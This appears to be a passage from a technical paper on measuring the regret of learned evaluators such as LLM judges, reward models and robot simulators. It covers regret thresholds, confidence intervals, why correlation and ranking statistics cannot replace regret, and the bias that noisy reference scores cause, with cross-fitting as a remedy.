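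### Choosing it after seeing the results

An auditor who tries several thresholds and reports one can often make either of two evaluators look better. *Preservation Is Not Enough for Width Growth* (Unlu, 2026) shows how easily this can happen. Unlu doubled the width of a small language model and continued training it. The candidates are different ways to set up the enlarged model, and the reference score is the validation loss summed over the next 16 or 128 training steps, where lower is better. Unlu tested five low-compute measurements for picking a candidate. They are formulas rather than trained scorers, but regret is calculated the same way.

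The table covers four of the measurements in 12 settings. Zero-step loss is the enlarged model's loss before further training. The other three come from a short trial run. Prediction drift measures how far the model's predictions move from those of the original model, and activation drift does the same for the size of its internal signals. Escape measures how much of each training update goes beyond what the model inherited from the smaller one. The last five columns give the number of settings with regret above each threshold.

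| Measurement | Mean regret | Maximum | >0 | >0.1 | >0.5 | >0.7 | >1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-step loss | 0.47 | 3.96 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Activation drift | 0.43 | 3.96 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Escape | 0.20 | 0.99 | 9 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Prediction drift | 0.02 | 0.11 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mean regret of 0.47 for zero-step loss is not representative of a typical setting. Regret was zero in seven settings and below 0.1 in two more, while a single setting with a regret of 3.96 accounted for 70% of the total. Without that setting, the mean would be 0.16.

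Whether activation drift or escape has fewer large regrets depends on the threshold. Activation drift has fewer at 0.1, more at 0.5, fewer at 0.7 and more again at 1. A researcher could choose a threshold that favors either one, and each comparison is decided by only one setting out of 12.

Plotting the fraction of decisions with large regret at every threshold avoids having to choose one. Prediction drift's curve is never above the curve of any of the other three measurements, so it has no more large regrets than they do, whichever threshold a reader picks. The evidence for prediction drift is therefore much firmer than the evidence for any ranking of activation drift against escape. The area under the whole curve is also the mean regret, because a decision with a regret of 0.6 counts at every threshold from 0 to 0.6 and so adds 0.6, divided by the number of decisions, to the area.

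A curve can still mislead if regret is measured in poorly chosen units. Unlu's regrets are based on losses summed over runs of different lengths, so a regret of 0.11 over 16 steps is about 0.007 per step, while 0.61 over 128 steps is about 0.005. A threshold of 0.5 counts only the second as large, although the first is worse per step. Prediction drift still has the lowest curve when regret is divided by the number of steps. The study has no repeated runs or uncertainty intervals. When several candidates tie on a measurement, the table uses the best of them. This may make zero-step loss look better than it is, since candidates that copy the original model almost exactly start with nearly the same loss.

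If an audit needs a single threshold, for example to decide whether to deploy an evaluator, the auditor should write it down before looking at the results. Viola uses a tolerance of five points throughout. Of 11 published evaluators, three lost more than that when choosing a policy for each task (7.1, 19.7 and 41.5 points). A fourth lost 4.2, so a tolerance of four points would have failed one more. For a larger set of audits, Viola also wrote down the hypotheses before reading any evaluator's scores. Five of the hypotheses' 25 parts followed closely from a theorem in the paper. Of the other 20, 14 held and six failed. The paper reports these failures, but the files have no public time stamp, so readers have to trust that the hypotheses came first.

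### Which decisions to count

A large regret is possible only if the pool contains a candidate much worse than the best. Decisions without such a candidate lower the fraction no matter how badly the evaluator chooses. In the Cosmos Policy audit by Liu and colleagues, for example, all eight candidates had identical outcomes in 82% of states.

Suppose an evaluator makes 1,000 decisions, and in 200 of them at least one candidate would have given a regret above the threshold. If the evaluator has a large regret in 50 decisions, the fraction is 5% of all decisions and 25% of the 200 where a large regret was possible. As with mean regret, both figures are worth reporting, along with the corresponding rates for a random choice. The 25% figure is better for comparing evaluators on pools from different sources.

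Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, counted only decisions where a blunder was possible. They studied chess positions with at most six pieces, for which a computer-generated table, called a tablebase, gives the exact result with perfect play. A blunder was any move that turned a winning position into a draw or a loss, or a drawn position into a loss. They preferred this definition because they found no clear-cut rule for identifying errors from a chess engine's scores.

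"Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection", a study of chess blunders, excludes positions that are already lost, since no move could make the result worse, and positions where every move preserves the result. For the rest, it calculates the "blunder potential", the share of legal moves that are blunders. This is the fraction of large-regret decisions expected from someone who moves at random. Among amateurs playing online, the blunder rate generally rose with the number of blunders available. The difficulty of the position predicted errors much better than the player's skill or the time left on the clock. If the same is true of learned evaluators, a lower fraction on a new set of prompts may simply mean that the prompts were easier.

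Fewer decisions can exceed the threshold as it rises. One user in the Lichess thread points out that a player whose winning chance is below 30% can't lose 30 percentage points, and so can't blunder by that rule even by giving away a queen. Another user replies that the site's code has a separate rule for moves that allow a forced checkmate. Lichess warns that long, one-sided endgames can raise a player's accuracy score, because few moves in them change the winning chances.

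*Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) tests in advance whether regret can be measured in a pool. If the candidate opportunity is smaller than the measurement noise, no experiment on the pool can show that a weaker verifier loses more. The study's pool initially failed this test, with an opportunity of at most 0.42 times the noise. The researchers therefore added weaker versions of the agent, made by deleting sections of its instructions. This makes errors measurable, but the resulting regrets apply to the enlarged pool, not the one the agent would normally produce.

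The denominator can be hard to recover from published figures, as in the edX study, *When Offline Selectors Cannot Beat the Best Single Model*. Each prediction of whether a student will drop out is either right or wrong, so regret is either 0 or 1, and mean regret equals the large-regret fraction at any threshold below 1. The paper describes this fraction as the fraction of test samples on which the selector picks a wrong model when a correct one exists, so the denominator could be all students or only those for whom some model was right.

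At least one of the five models was right for 82.5% of students. One learned selector, trained to imitate the best choice, was right for 75.2%. It therefore missed an available correct model for 7.3% of all students, or 8.8% of those for whom one existed. The paper reports 8.9%, which suggests that it counted only the second group. The best single model was right for 76.2%, so the same calculation gives a regret of 6.3% or 7.6%, but the paper reports 5.9%. The learned selector trailed the best single model by about one point in accuracy but by three points in reported regret. In a larger test with 2,000 students, both were right for 75.3%.

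Another way to compare two evaluators on the same pools is to measure the share of decisions where their choices differ, which *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* calls the swap rate. If they choose differently in 3% of decisions, their large-regret fractions differ by at most three percentage points, whatever the threshold.

### How uncertain the fraction is

Large regrets are often rare, so even an audit of 100 decisions can leave a wide range of possible rates. Five large regrets in 100 independent decisions give an exact 95% binomial interval of 1.6% to 11.3%. If only 20 of the 100 decisions could have had a large regret, the rate among those 20 is 25%, with an interval of 9% to 49%.

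If an audit finds no large regrets, the true rate may still be above zero. At a rate of p, the chance of finding none in 300 independent decisions is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so 1% is the upper 95% confidence limit. A common shortcut for estimating this limit is to divide three by the number of decisions. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 decisions with no large regrets. If a failure occurs on average once in 200 decisions, an audit of 300 has a 22% chance of missing it, which matters if one such failure could seriously injure someone.

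These limits assume the decisions are independent, but audits often take several from the same conversation, video or robot run. Suppose the 300 decisions come from 30 conversations, ten from each. If decisions within a conversation always succeed or fail together, the audit has only 30 independent observations, and the upper limit rises from 1% to about 10%.

When the correlation within a conversation is weaker, statisticians often divide the number of decisions by

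1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of decisions per conversation and ρ is the correlation between them. With ρ = 0.5, the 300 decisions are worth about 55 independent ones, and the upper limit is about 5%. An audit with no large regrets provides no data for estimating ρ, so the cautious approach is to count conversations.

When an audit finds large regrets, the auditor can estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole clusters. Weng and Huang did this when they compared two ways to choose a video verifier. They had several statements about each of 400 videos, so they resampled the videos and kept all the statements about a video together. They also repeated the choice of verifier in each resample, since a different set of videos might have led to a different choice. Choosing with the less suitable test lowered accuracy by 8.9 points, with an interval from 2.5 to 15.3. Resampling can't help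 when the audit finds no large regrets, because every resample will also contain none.

A small audit may be unable to detect a trend in regret. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* used 20 test tasks, so each candidate's score was uncertain by about ±0.24. The paper estimates that it would take about 220 tasks to confirm that regret grows as the verifier gets weaker. Errors in the reference scores add to the uncertainty because they can push decisions over the threshold.

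### Regret in the middle of a search

Some systems use an evaluator repeatedly to guide a search, and the final choice may have little regret even if earlier ones had a lot. In *JET* (Teng, Cai and An, 2026), a language model rewrote a shopping agent's program over 40 rounds. After each round, a judge scored the new version, and the system kept the version with the highest score so far. The true reward, from 0 to 1, was hidden during the search, and the researchers used it afterwards to calculate regret.

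The researchers compared a judge that followed a fixed rubric with one that began as a simple program. Before the searches began, a language model had improved this program using labelled examples of clothing purchases. The searches used other kinds of products. Each judge guided five separate searches, and the researchers then had both judges choose among the same saved programs after every round.

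On programs from searches that the rubric judge guided, that judge had positive regret in an average of 17 of the 40 rounds, and the improved judge had none. On programs from the other searches, the rubric judge had positive regret in 18 rounds and the improved judge in eight. The largest regret in each search averaged 0.25 for the rubric judge and 0.02 for the improved judge. The counts include any regret above zero, however small, so the maximum is needed to show that some losses were serious.

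A single error by the judge could account for regret in 17 of 40 rounds, because programs stay in the pool once they have been generated. If the judge underrates a good program in round 10, the regret can continue until the judge prefers one at least as good. The independent units are therefore the five searches, and a binomial interval based on 40 decisions, or on 200 across all five searches, would be far too narrow.

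By the end of the search, little regret remained. The rubric judge's final choices had a mean reward of 0.697, and the best programs from the same searches averaged 0.705. The improved judge's searches reached 0.780, so perfect final selection would have closed only about 10% of the gap between the two judges. The rest was support regret, because the rubric judge's searches never produced programs as good as those from the improved judge's searches.

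The judge probably contributed to that support regret. Its scores determined which program the language model was shown as the current best, and its written comments suggested changes, so a mistake in an early round could lead to worse candidates later. An audit of the final choice would miss this effect. Counting regret in every round would reveal the mistakes but not how much they worsened later candidates. Measuring that would require running the search again with a better judge.

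## Why correlation and ranking accuracy cannot replace regret

Published validations of learned evaluators usually report how well the evaluator's scores agree with the reference, often as a single correlation, and seldom report regret. Readers take a high value to mean that they can trust the evaluator's choices. Viola compares this to an old mistake in weather forecasting. In 1884, John Finley's tornado forecasts were 96.6% correct, but critics pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been correct 98.2% of the time. Finley's figure mostly reflected how rare tornadoes are. Similarly, a high correlation may mostly reflect that some prompts are easier than others, which doesn't help in choosing between answers to the same prompt.

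### Five statistics on one small table

Suppose three models, A, B and C, each answer an easy question and a hard one. The table gives the reference scores and the scores from four evaluators, each with a different fault.

| | Easy: A | Easy: B | Easy: C | Hard: A | Hard: B | Hard: C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Order reversed | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
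| Top two swapped | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Bottom two swapped | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Questions swapped | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Five statistics are in common use:

- Pooled correlation is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between learned and reference scores over all six answers together.
- Within-pool correlation subtracts each question's average from both sets of scores before correlating them, which leaves only the differences between answers to the same question.
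- Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs of answers to the same question that the evaluator puts in the right order.
- Top-1 accuracy is the share of questions for which the evaluator picks the best answer.
- Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) comes from work on robot simulators. For each answer, take the other answers that the evaluator orders wrongly against it and find the largest gap in reference score. MMRV is the average of these gaps over all answers, counting zero where there is no error.

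| Evaluator | Pooled | Within-pool | Pairwise | Top-1 | MMRV | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order reversed | 0.86 | −1 | 0% | 0% | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Top two swapped | 0.97 | 0.50 | 67% | 0% | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Bottom two swapped | 0.97 | 0.50 | 67% | 100% | 0.07 | 0 |
| Questions swapped | −0.86 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The evaluator with the reversed order picks the worst answer to both questions, yet its pooled correlation is 0.86. The one that confuses the two questions picks the best answer both times but has a pooled correlation of −0.86. About 93% of the variation in the reference scores lies between the questions, so differences between the questions largely determine the pooled correlation. An evaluator that gave each answer its question's average score couldn't choose among the three answers to a question, but its pooled correlation would be 0.965.

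Within-pool correlation, pairwise accuracy and MMRV ignore the difference in difficulty, but they give the same value whether the evaluator swaps the top two answers or the bottom two, although only a swap at the top causes regret. Top-1 accuracy separates those cases, but it is 0% both for the evaluator with a regret of 0.10 per question, which is the average for a random choice, and for the one with a regret of 0.20.

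### A judge that mostly agreed about the prompts

Landesberg measured the problem on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. Each prompt had four candidates, three from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model (one of them written under different instructions) and one from a larger Llama model. The judge was GPT-5, and the reference was a quality score supplied with the data.

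The pooled correlation was 0.47, which many teams would accept, but the correlation within prompts was only 0.27 (95% interval 0.23 to 0.30). The judge picked the best answer for 31.6% of prompts, compared with 25% for random choice. Recovery, the share of the possible gain over random choice that the judge achieved, was 21.0%.

Differences between prompts made up 81% of the variation in the reference scores and 74% of the variation in the judge's scores. The pooled correlation is a weighted sum of the between-prompt and within-prompt correlations, and the within-prompt correlation has a weight of √(0.19 × 0.26), or about 0.22. The within-prompt correlation was 0.27, so it contributed 0.06 to the pooled correlation. The other 0.41 came from agreement about which prompts had received good answers overall.

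Ties further weakened the judge's already weak signal. The judge gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs, while the reference did so in only 16%. When the judge scored one answer higher, it agreed with the reference 67.6% of the time. Counting each tie as half right lowers that figure to 55.2%.

The pooled correlation can also go up while the choices stay the same. Landesberg recalibrated five judges' scores without changing the order of the scores. Their pooled correlations rose by about 23% on average, and recovery changed by −0.3 points.

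Results from different sets of candidates are even harder to compare, as the table shows. The judge and the reference also vary between some rows.

| Candidates | Prompts | Pooled | Within-pool | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four answers from similar models | 5,000 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 21.0% |
| The same, plus a deliberately bad answer | 5,000 | 0.82 | not reported | 67.2% |
| Maths answers marked right or wrong | 512 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 30% |
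| Four answers from one model | 24 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 2.2% |

The bad answers raised the pooled correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 without making the judge any better at telling good answers apart. They also inflated recovery, so an audit should use candidates like those the system will face. The last row is the closest to ordinary best-of-N, and it shows a high pooled correlation but almost no benefit from selection. The 2.2% is a very rough estimate because it comes from only 24 prompts.

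### From pairs to pools

A judge that gives two answers the same score may still prefer one when it compares them directly. Landesberg tested this with GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs of answers. Direct comparison reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery in choosing the better of two from 21.1% to 61.2%. The set included 500 easy pairs with a deliberately bad answer, which inflated the recovery figures. The results are more convincing for the 3,662 pairs that the judge had scored equally but the reference had not. When it compared these directly, the judge nearly always chose one, and 78.5% of its choices were right.

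The gain did not carry over to a stricter test with four candidates, in which the judge compared all six pairs for each prompt. GPT-4.1-mini recovered 12.3% this way on 100 prompts, compared with 26.2% when it scored each answer separately. GPT-5 recovered 68.6% instead of 79.8% on 40 prompts. The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens. These samples are small, and a larger analysis of 3,741 prompts found the opposite, with recovery rising from 20.7% to 51.3%, but hardly any of those prompts had all six comparisons. A developer who plans to choose among four answers would therefore be safest testing the judge on four.

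High pairwise accuracy is also weaker evidence of good selection when the pool is larger. Five candidates form ten pairs, and swapping only the top two leaves the other nine pairs in the right order. An evaluator can therefore have 90% pairwise accuracy and pick the wrong candidate every time. With 32 candidates there are 496 pairs, and the same error gives a pairwise accuracy of 99.8%.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, found a drop of this kind in judges of research agents, which are programs that search for evidence and write reports from it. The researchers took a record of an agent's work, or its final report, and edited one flaw into a copy. A judge was right if it gave the original a strictly higher score. The best judges were right for 45.7% of flaws in reasoning, 54.5% of flaws in the use of tools and 47.5% of flaws in reports. (A tie counts as an error, so guessing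 is not a 50% baseline here.)

Accuracy fell when the judge had to pick the original out of a group with four to seven flawed copies. It fell most for records of the agent's work, where the judge had to compare several long documents. Some drop is inevitable, since the original has to beat every copy. A judge that picked the original in 90% of single comparisons would pick it over all six copies only 53% of the time if the comparisons were independent. The benchmark doesn't measure how much worse each copy is, so a wrong pick could be a serious loss or a trivial one.

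Pool size matters in the same way for AUROC, the chance that a right answer gets a higher score than a wrong one. Suppose a fifth of all answers are right. A lenient verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, while a strict verifier accepts 80% of right answers and no wrong ones. Both have an AUROC of 0.90 if ties count as half, and both pick a right answer 32.8% of the time in pools of two. In very large pools, the strict verifier always picks a right answer, but the lenient one does so only 69% of the time because 31% of the answers it accepts are wrong.

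*ROC-n-reroll* proves that the accuracy of best-of-N depends on the whole curve of true against false acceptances, whereas AUROC is only the area under that curve. The paper also shows that results from small pools generally can't predict results from large ones. For a system that picks at random among accepted answers, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) shows that wrongly accepted answers lower the success rate by at most N times the rate at which the verifier accepts wrong answers. If that rate is 1%, the loss is at most four percentage points in a pool of four, but in a pool of 100 the limit is 100 points, which excludes no possible loss.

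### How much regret a correlation allows

Viola asks how bad an evaluator's choices could be, given only its published statistic and the number of candidates. The answer is the worst case over every evaluator and every table of reference scores consistent with that statistic. For a pooled correlation r, a simple version of the argument has four steps.

1. Rescale the learned scores to fit the reference scores as closely as possible. For a positive r, this changes neither the choices nor the correlation. The squared error that remains is (1 − r²) × S, where S is the sum of the squared differences between the reference scores and their overall average.
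2. To pick a candidate that is worse than the best one by a gap g, the evaluator must score it at least as high as the best. The smallest squared error that allows this comes from moving both scores to the midpoint. Each moves by g/2, so the total is at least 2 × (g/2)² = g²/2.
3. With T pools of K candidates and reference scores between 0 and 1, S is at most KT/4. Making the same mistake in every pool adds at least Tg²/2 of squared error, and this must fit within (1 − r²)KT/4.
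4. Solving for g gives

mean regret ≤ √(K(1 − r²)/2).

Because of the second step, small mistakes can add up to a large loss with little squared error. Ten mistakes of 0.1 lose as much as one mistake of 1.0, but they require only 0.05 of squared error instead of 0.5. An evaluator can therefore lose a little at every decision and keep a high correlation. In the small table, the formula allows a mean regret of up to 0.32 at a correlation of 0.97, while one of the two evaluators with that correlation lost 0.10 and the other lost nothing.

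A sharper analysis shows when a correlation guarantees nothing at all, which Viola calls vacuous. With three or more candidates, this is so unless

1 − r² < 2.92/K.

With 15 candidates, a correlation of 0.9 does not rule out even the largest possible regret. With 32, the correlation must exceed about 0.954 to rule it out.

MMRV gives a bound that is easier to derive. Suppose the evaluator picks a candidate that is worse than the best by g, and no other candidate ties with the pick. The evaluator has then ordered these two wrongly, so each of them contributes at least g to the sum of violations. The pool's average over K candidates is at least 2g/K. Averaging over pools and rearranging gives

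mean regret ≤ K × MMRV/2.

If the pick can tie with other candidates, only the best candidate's violation is certain to count, so the limit on regret doubles. In the small table, the limit is 0.10 for both evaluators with an MMRV of 0.07. The evaluator that swapped the top two candidates had a regret of exactly 0.10, and the one that swapped the bottom two had zero regret.

The next table shows the value each statistic must reach to guarantee a mean regret of at most five points with five candidates. Spearman's coefficient is the correlation between the two sets of ranks.

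| Statistic | Largest mean regret it allows | Value needed |
|---|---|---|
| MMRV, no ties for first place | K × MMRV/2 | at most 0.02 |
| Pairwise accuracy A | (1 − A) × K(K − 1)/2 | at least 99.5% |
| Pooled correlation r | √(K(1 − r²)/2) | at least about 0.9995 |
| Pooled Spearman coefficient s | K × ((1 − s)/4)^(1/3) | at least 0.999996 |

Few published correlations come close to guaranteeing low regret. Viola collected 51 correlations from eleven papers on robot evaluators, and none was high enough to guarantee regret of five points or less. The highest, 0.995, still allowed regret of 14.4 points. Four larger audits covered 798 correlations, of which 766 gave no useful bound on regret.

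| Audit | Options per decision | Correlations | Vacuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metrics for machine translation | 10 to 20 | 702 | 673 |
| Small models used to choose training data | 25 | 13 | 10 |
| Reward models in best-of-32 | 32 | 70 | 70 |
| Quick scores for neural network designs | 15,625 | 13 | 13 |

The highest pooled correlation among the reward models was 0.473, less than half the value that would have guaranteed anything.

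When there are few options, MMRV usually bounds regret more tightly than correlation does. Its bound was tighter in 32 of the 47 robot validations that reported both statistics, and the correlation's was tighter in four. But MMRV guaranteed a regret of at most five points in only seven of the 48 validations that reported it, and it helps very little in large pools. Even with the full table of outcomes, it ruled out the largest possible regret for only one of the 70 reward-model results, and for that one it still allowed a regret of 99.2 points. MMRV also counts wrong orderings among poor candidates that the system would never choose. Viola gives a table on which an evaluator always picks the best option, yet its MMRV allows a regret of 0.375, more than the 0.200 its correlation allows.

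Publishing the table of reference scores gives a tighter limit on regret, because the worst case then covers only evaluators for that table. Even so, one automatic checker of web agents had a correlation of 0.931 with expert judgments, and on its table that correlation does not rule out any level of regret. Scores based only on each task's average success rate would have matched that correlation.

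### One choice per task, or one choice for all tasks

So far the evaluator has picked a candidate separately for each prompt or task, which requires scores that put the candidates in the right order within each task. A developer who instead wants to deploy a single model for everything will compare the models' average scores. The score levels must then be right too, because a large lead on one task can outweigh a small deficit on another.

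In an example from Viola's proof, model A has reference scores of 0.6 on one task and 0 on another, and model B has 0 and 0.5. An evaluator gives A scores of 0.1 and 0, and B scores of 0 and 0.9. It ranks the models correctly on both tasks, so its MMRV is zero and choosing a model separately for each task gives zero regret. But its scores average 0.05 for A and 0.45 for B, so the developer deploys B, whose reference scores average 0.25, compared with 0.30 for A.

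An evaluator can also pick the best model overall but the wrong one on a particular task. Suppose A succeeds on two tasks and B fails on both. If the evaluator scores A at 0 and 1, and B at 0.1 and 0, it picks B on the first task. A still has the higher average score, so using the averages to choose a single model to deploy gives zero regret.

Viola proves that no single number can track both the regret of choosing a candidate for each task and the regret of choosing one candidate for all tasks. With real evaluators, either regret can be the larger one. On four real-robot tasks, using the SIMPLER simulator to choose a policy for each task gave a regret of 41.5 points, but using it to choose a single policy correctly identified the best one. Using the checker of web agents gave a regret of 7.1 points when choosing an agent for each task and 12.5 points when choosing one agent for all tasks.

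Statistics that only compare options within a task can't rule out losses in the second kind of decision. For WorldGym, a learned world model that evaluates robot policies, even a perfect mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) would be compatible with a loss of 52 points from deploying the wrong policy. The pooled correlation of 0.785, combined with the published outcomes, rules out any such loss. Viola therefore recommends publishing the full tables of learned and reference scores or, failing that, the MMRV and each option's average learned and reference scores.

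### Random errors usually cost far less

These bounds cover evaluators that almost nobody would build, including ones whose mistakes do the most damage possible for a given correlation. An evaluator with a vacuous correlation can still choose well. In the audit of neural network designs, every correlation was vacuous, and even with the full table each one allowed a loss of 67 points of accuracy, but the best of the scoring methods lost 2.0 points and the median one lost 5.4.

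Random errors do much less harm because, if their typical size σ is small, they can reorder two candidates only when the gap between them is also small. Halving σ roughly halves the chance that two candidates are close enough to swap and halves the loss when they do, so expected regret falls to about a quarter. The bound based on correlation only halves, because it depends on the square root of 1 − r², which shrinks with σ².

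Viola checked this by adding random errors to nine published tables of outcomes. The correlation's bound was 31 times the average regret when σ was 0.08 and 180 times when σ was 0.01. For MMRV, the bound was 4.6 and 6.5 times the average regret. The correlation's bound therefore becomes more pessimistic relative to the average regret as the evaluator improves. The calculation assumes independent errors, and an evaluator with a length bias or a blind spot could do considerably worse.

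If the learned and reference scores within a pool are jointly normal, the chosen candidate's expected lead over the average equals the best candidate's expected lead multiplied by the within-pool correlation, so recovery equals the correlation. Landesberg's results for five judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts come close to this.

| Judge | Pooled | Within-pool | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
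| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The rule is not always reliable. On 300 prompts from RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, the within-pool correlation was 0.63, but recovery was 86.7%.

The pooled correlation ranks the five judges in the same order as recovery does. When every judge scores the same answers, prompt difficulty varies in the same way for all of them, so a higher correlation can be a reasonable sign of better choices. The correlation is much less useful for predicting how well one judge will choose.

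### Statistics that follow actual regret

Viola's audits include many evaluators for each table of outcomes, so they can show which statistics rank evaluators in the same order as regret. The next table uses Kendall's coefficient, which is 1 when a better value of the statistic always goes with lower regret, about 0 when there is no relation, and −1 when the order is reversed. The figures for translation and reward models are medians over several tables of outcomes.

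| Audit | Pooled correlation | Within-pool correlation | Pairwise accuracy | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation metrics | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Choice of training data | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Reward models | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| Neural network designs | 0.35 | 0.30 | not reported | −0.04 |

Pairwise accuracy did well here despite its weak guarantee, and no statistic did best in every audit. Network designs were the hardest case, probably because most of the 15,625 designs are never close to being chosen, so their order has little to do with the choice. Precision@100, which is based on the designs a method ranks highest, had a coefficient of 0.79 for the regret of training a method's top 100 designs, compared with 0.22 for Spearman's coefficient.

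Robot planning shows the same difference between ranking all candidates and ranking the top ones. In *AD-WM*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a world model to preserve how an action changes the predicted outcome. The planner uses the cross-entropy method, keeping the 30 of 300 action sequences with the lowest predicted cost in each round. On difficult starts in the cube-moving task, the new model raised success from 3.7% to 52.0%.

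The researchers also executed fixed sets of 300 sequences to find out which was best. The older model kept the best one among its 30 in 19.8% of cases and the new model in only 13.5%, not far above the 10% expected from a random 30. But the best sequence the new model kept fell short of the best of all 300 by only 2.9% of the range of real costs, compared with 7.4% for the older model. Measuring only whether the best candidate survived would have favoured the older model, which almost always failed.

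Across 15 trained models, those with lower regret among the kept sequences tended to have higher success, with a rank correlation of 0.86. Accuracy in ranking all 300 sequences had a rank correlation of −0.40 with success, and the model design with the lowest prediction error was the worst planner. The −0.40 is weak evidence because the five designs hardly differed in their average accuracy in ranking the full set (0.448 to 0.470). The 15 models are also only three training runs of each design, all on the cube task. Each model measured real costs with its own image encoder, so the regrets are not on a common scale. A physical measure, such as the cube's final distance from the goal, would make the comparison more reliable.

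## When the reference scores are noisy or wrong

The calculations so far mostly assume the reference scores are correct. But a score can be wrong by chance, as when a robot tests a good grasp once and the bottle slips. It can also be wrong in the same direction every time, as when a stronger model overrates long answers. Chance errors make regret look too large, and further measurements can correct much of this. A consistent bias can make regret look too large or too small, and repeating the same measurement doesn't remove it.

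### Why noise makes regret look too large

Suppose each measured score is the candidate's true score plus a chance error that averages zero. The auditor treats the candidate with the highest measured score as the best available, but that score is often high partly because of a lucky error. This is the optimizer's curse in the reference scores. The system chose its candidate without seeing these measurements, so that candidate's score is not inflated on average. Measured regret, the difference between the two scores, therefore overstates true regret on average.

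Suppose four answers are equally good and their reference scores have normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ. True regret is zero whichever answer the system chose. The largest of the four errors averages 1.03σ and the chosen answer's error averages zero, so measured regret averages 1.03σ. Smith and Winkler's calculations, reproduced in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019), give 0.56σ for two candidates and 1.54σ for ten. If σ is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, an audit of pools with four equal answers would report a mean regret of about 0.10, although true regret is zero. About 18% of the decisions would appear to have large regret if the threshold were 0.2.

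A single pass-or-fail trial is especially noisy. Suppose four grasps each work half the time and the robot tries each one once. At least one grasp succeeds in 15 cases out of 16, while the chosen grasp succeeds in half. The measured regret is 44 points, although no chooser could have done better than 50%.

de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026) prove in *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* that real differences between the candidates can only reduce this bias, so it is largest when they are tied. If one of the four answers is better than the others by 2σ, the bias falls from 1.03σ to about 0.12σ. When the candidates are tied, averaging four measurements of each one halves the bias.

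Errors that the candidates share do less harm. In an example from Smith and Winkler, two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time. If the errors always match, this falls to 50%, and the higher estimate is correct on average. An auditor can therefore have one physician mark all the answers in a pool, so that a harsh marker lowers every score alike.

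Noise doesn't bias a comparison between two evaluators on the same pools, because both regrets use the same inflated best score and the excess cancels when the auditor subtracts one from the other. But noise does lower measured recovery. If an evaluator gains 10 points over random choice out of a possible 15, its recovery is 67%. If noise inflates the best score by 5 points, the possible gain appears to be 20 and measured recovery falls to 50%.

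All this assumes that the evaluator was not trained on the reference measurements. If it was, it may favor candidates whose reference scores are too high by chance, and measured regret can then be too low.

### The same bias in algorithm selection

Researchers who choose between programs have met this problem too. *ASlib* (2015), a library of test data for algorithm selection, includes a measure called the misclassification penalty. It is the gap between the selected program's performance and that of the best program for the problem, which is the same as regret. The best program is the one picked by the virtual best solver, the field's term for a perfect chooser.

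Cameron, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2016) showed in *Bias in Algorithm Portfolio Performance Evaluation* that the usual way of measuring the virtual best solver, a hypothetical perfect chooser among programs, overstated its performance. Many programs for solving logic problems make random choices as they search, so their running times vary from run to run. Researchers typically ran each program once per problem and credited the virtual best solver with the shortest time.

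In an extreme case, the candidates are ten copies of the same program, whose running time follows an exponential distribution with an average of 700 seconds. Choosing between them can't save any time. Yet the shortest of ten runs averages 70 seconds, so the usual method would give a regret of 630 seconds.

Cameron and colleagues measured the effect on real programs by running 21 randomised solvers 50 times each on 50 problems. They scored running time, with a heavy penalty for runs that did not solve the problem within the time limit. The perfect chooser scored 5,961 seconds when it picked from one run per solver, and 8,367 seconds when it picked the solver with the best average on each problem. The single best solver scored 21,350 seconds, so nearly 16% of the apparent room for improvement was luck. The bias grew with the number of solvers and shrank with repeated runs.

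The shortest run is still the right standard for someone who starts every program at once and stops when one finishes, but not for a selector that must commit to one program, because luck in a single run can't be predicted. The same applies to a robot that can attempt only one grasp.

### Cross-fitting

Cross-fitting removes the advantage of a lucky error by picking the best candidate on one part of the reference data and scoring it on another. It works as follows:

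1. Measure every candidate several times and divide the measurements at random into two halves, A and B.
2. Find the candidate with the highest average score in half A.
3. Using only half B, subtract the system's chosen candidate's average from that candidate's average.
4. Swap the halves, repeat steps 2 and 3, and average the two results.
5. Repeat with new random splits, then average over the splits and over all decisions.

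If each candidate is a prompt or a model that the auditor scores on many test questions, the auditor can split the questions instead.

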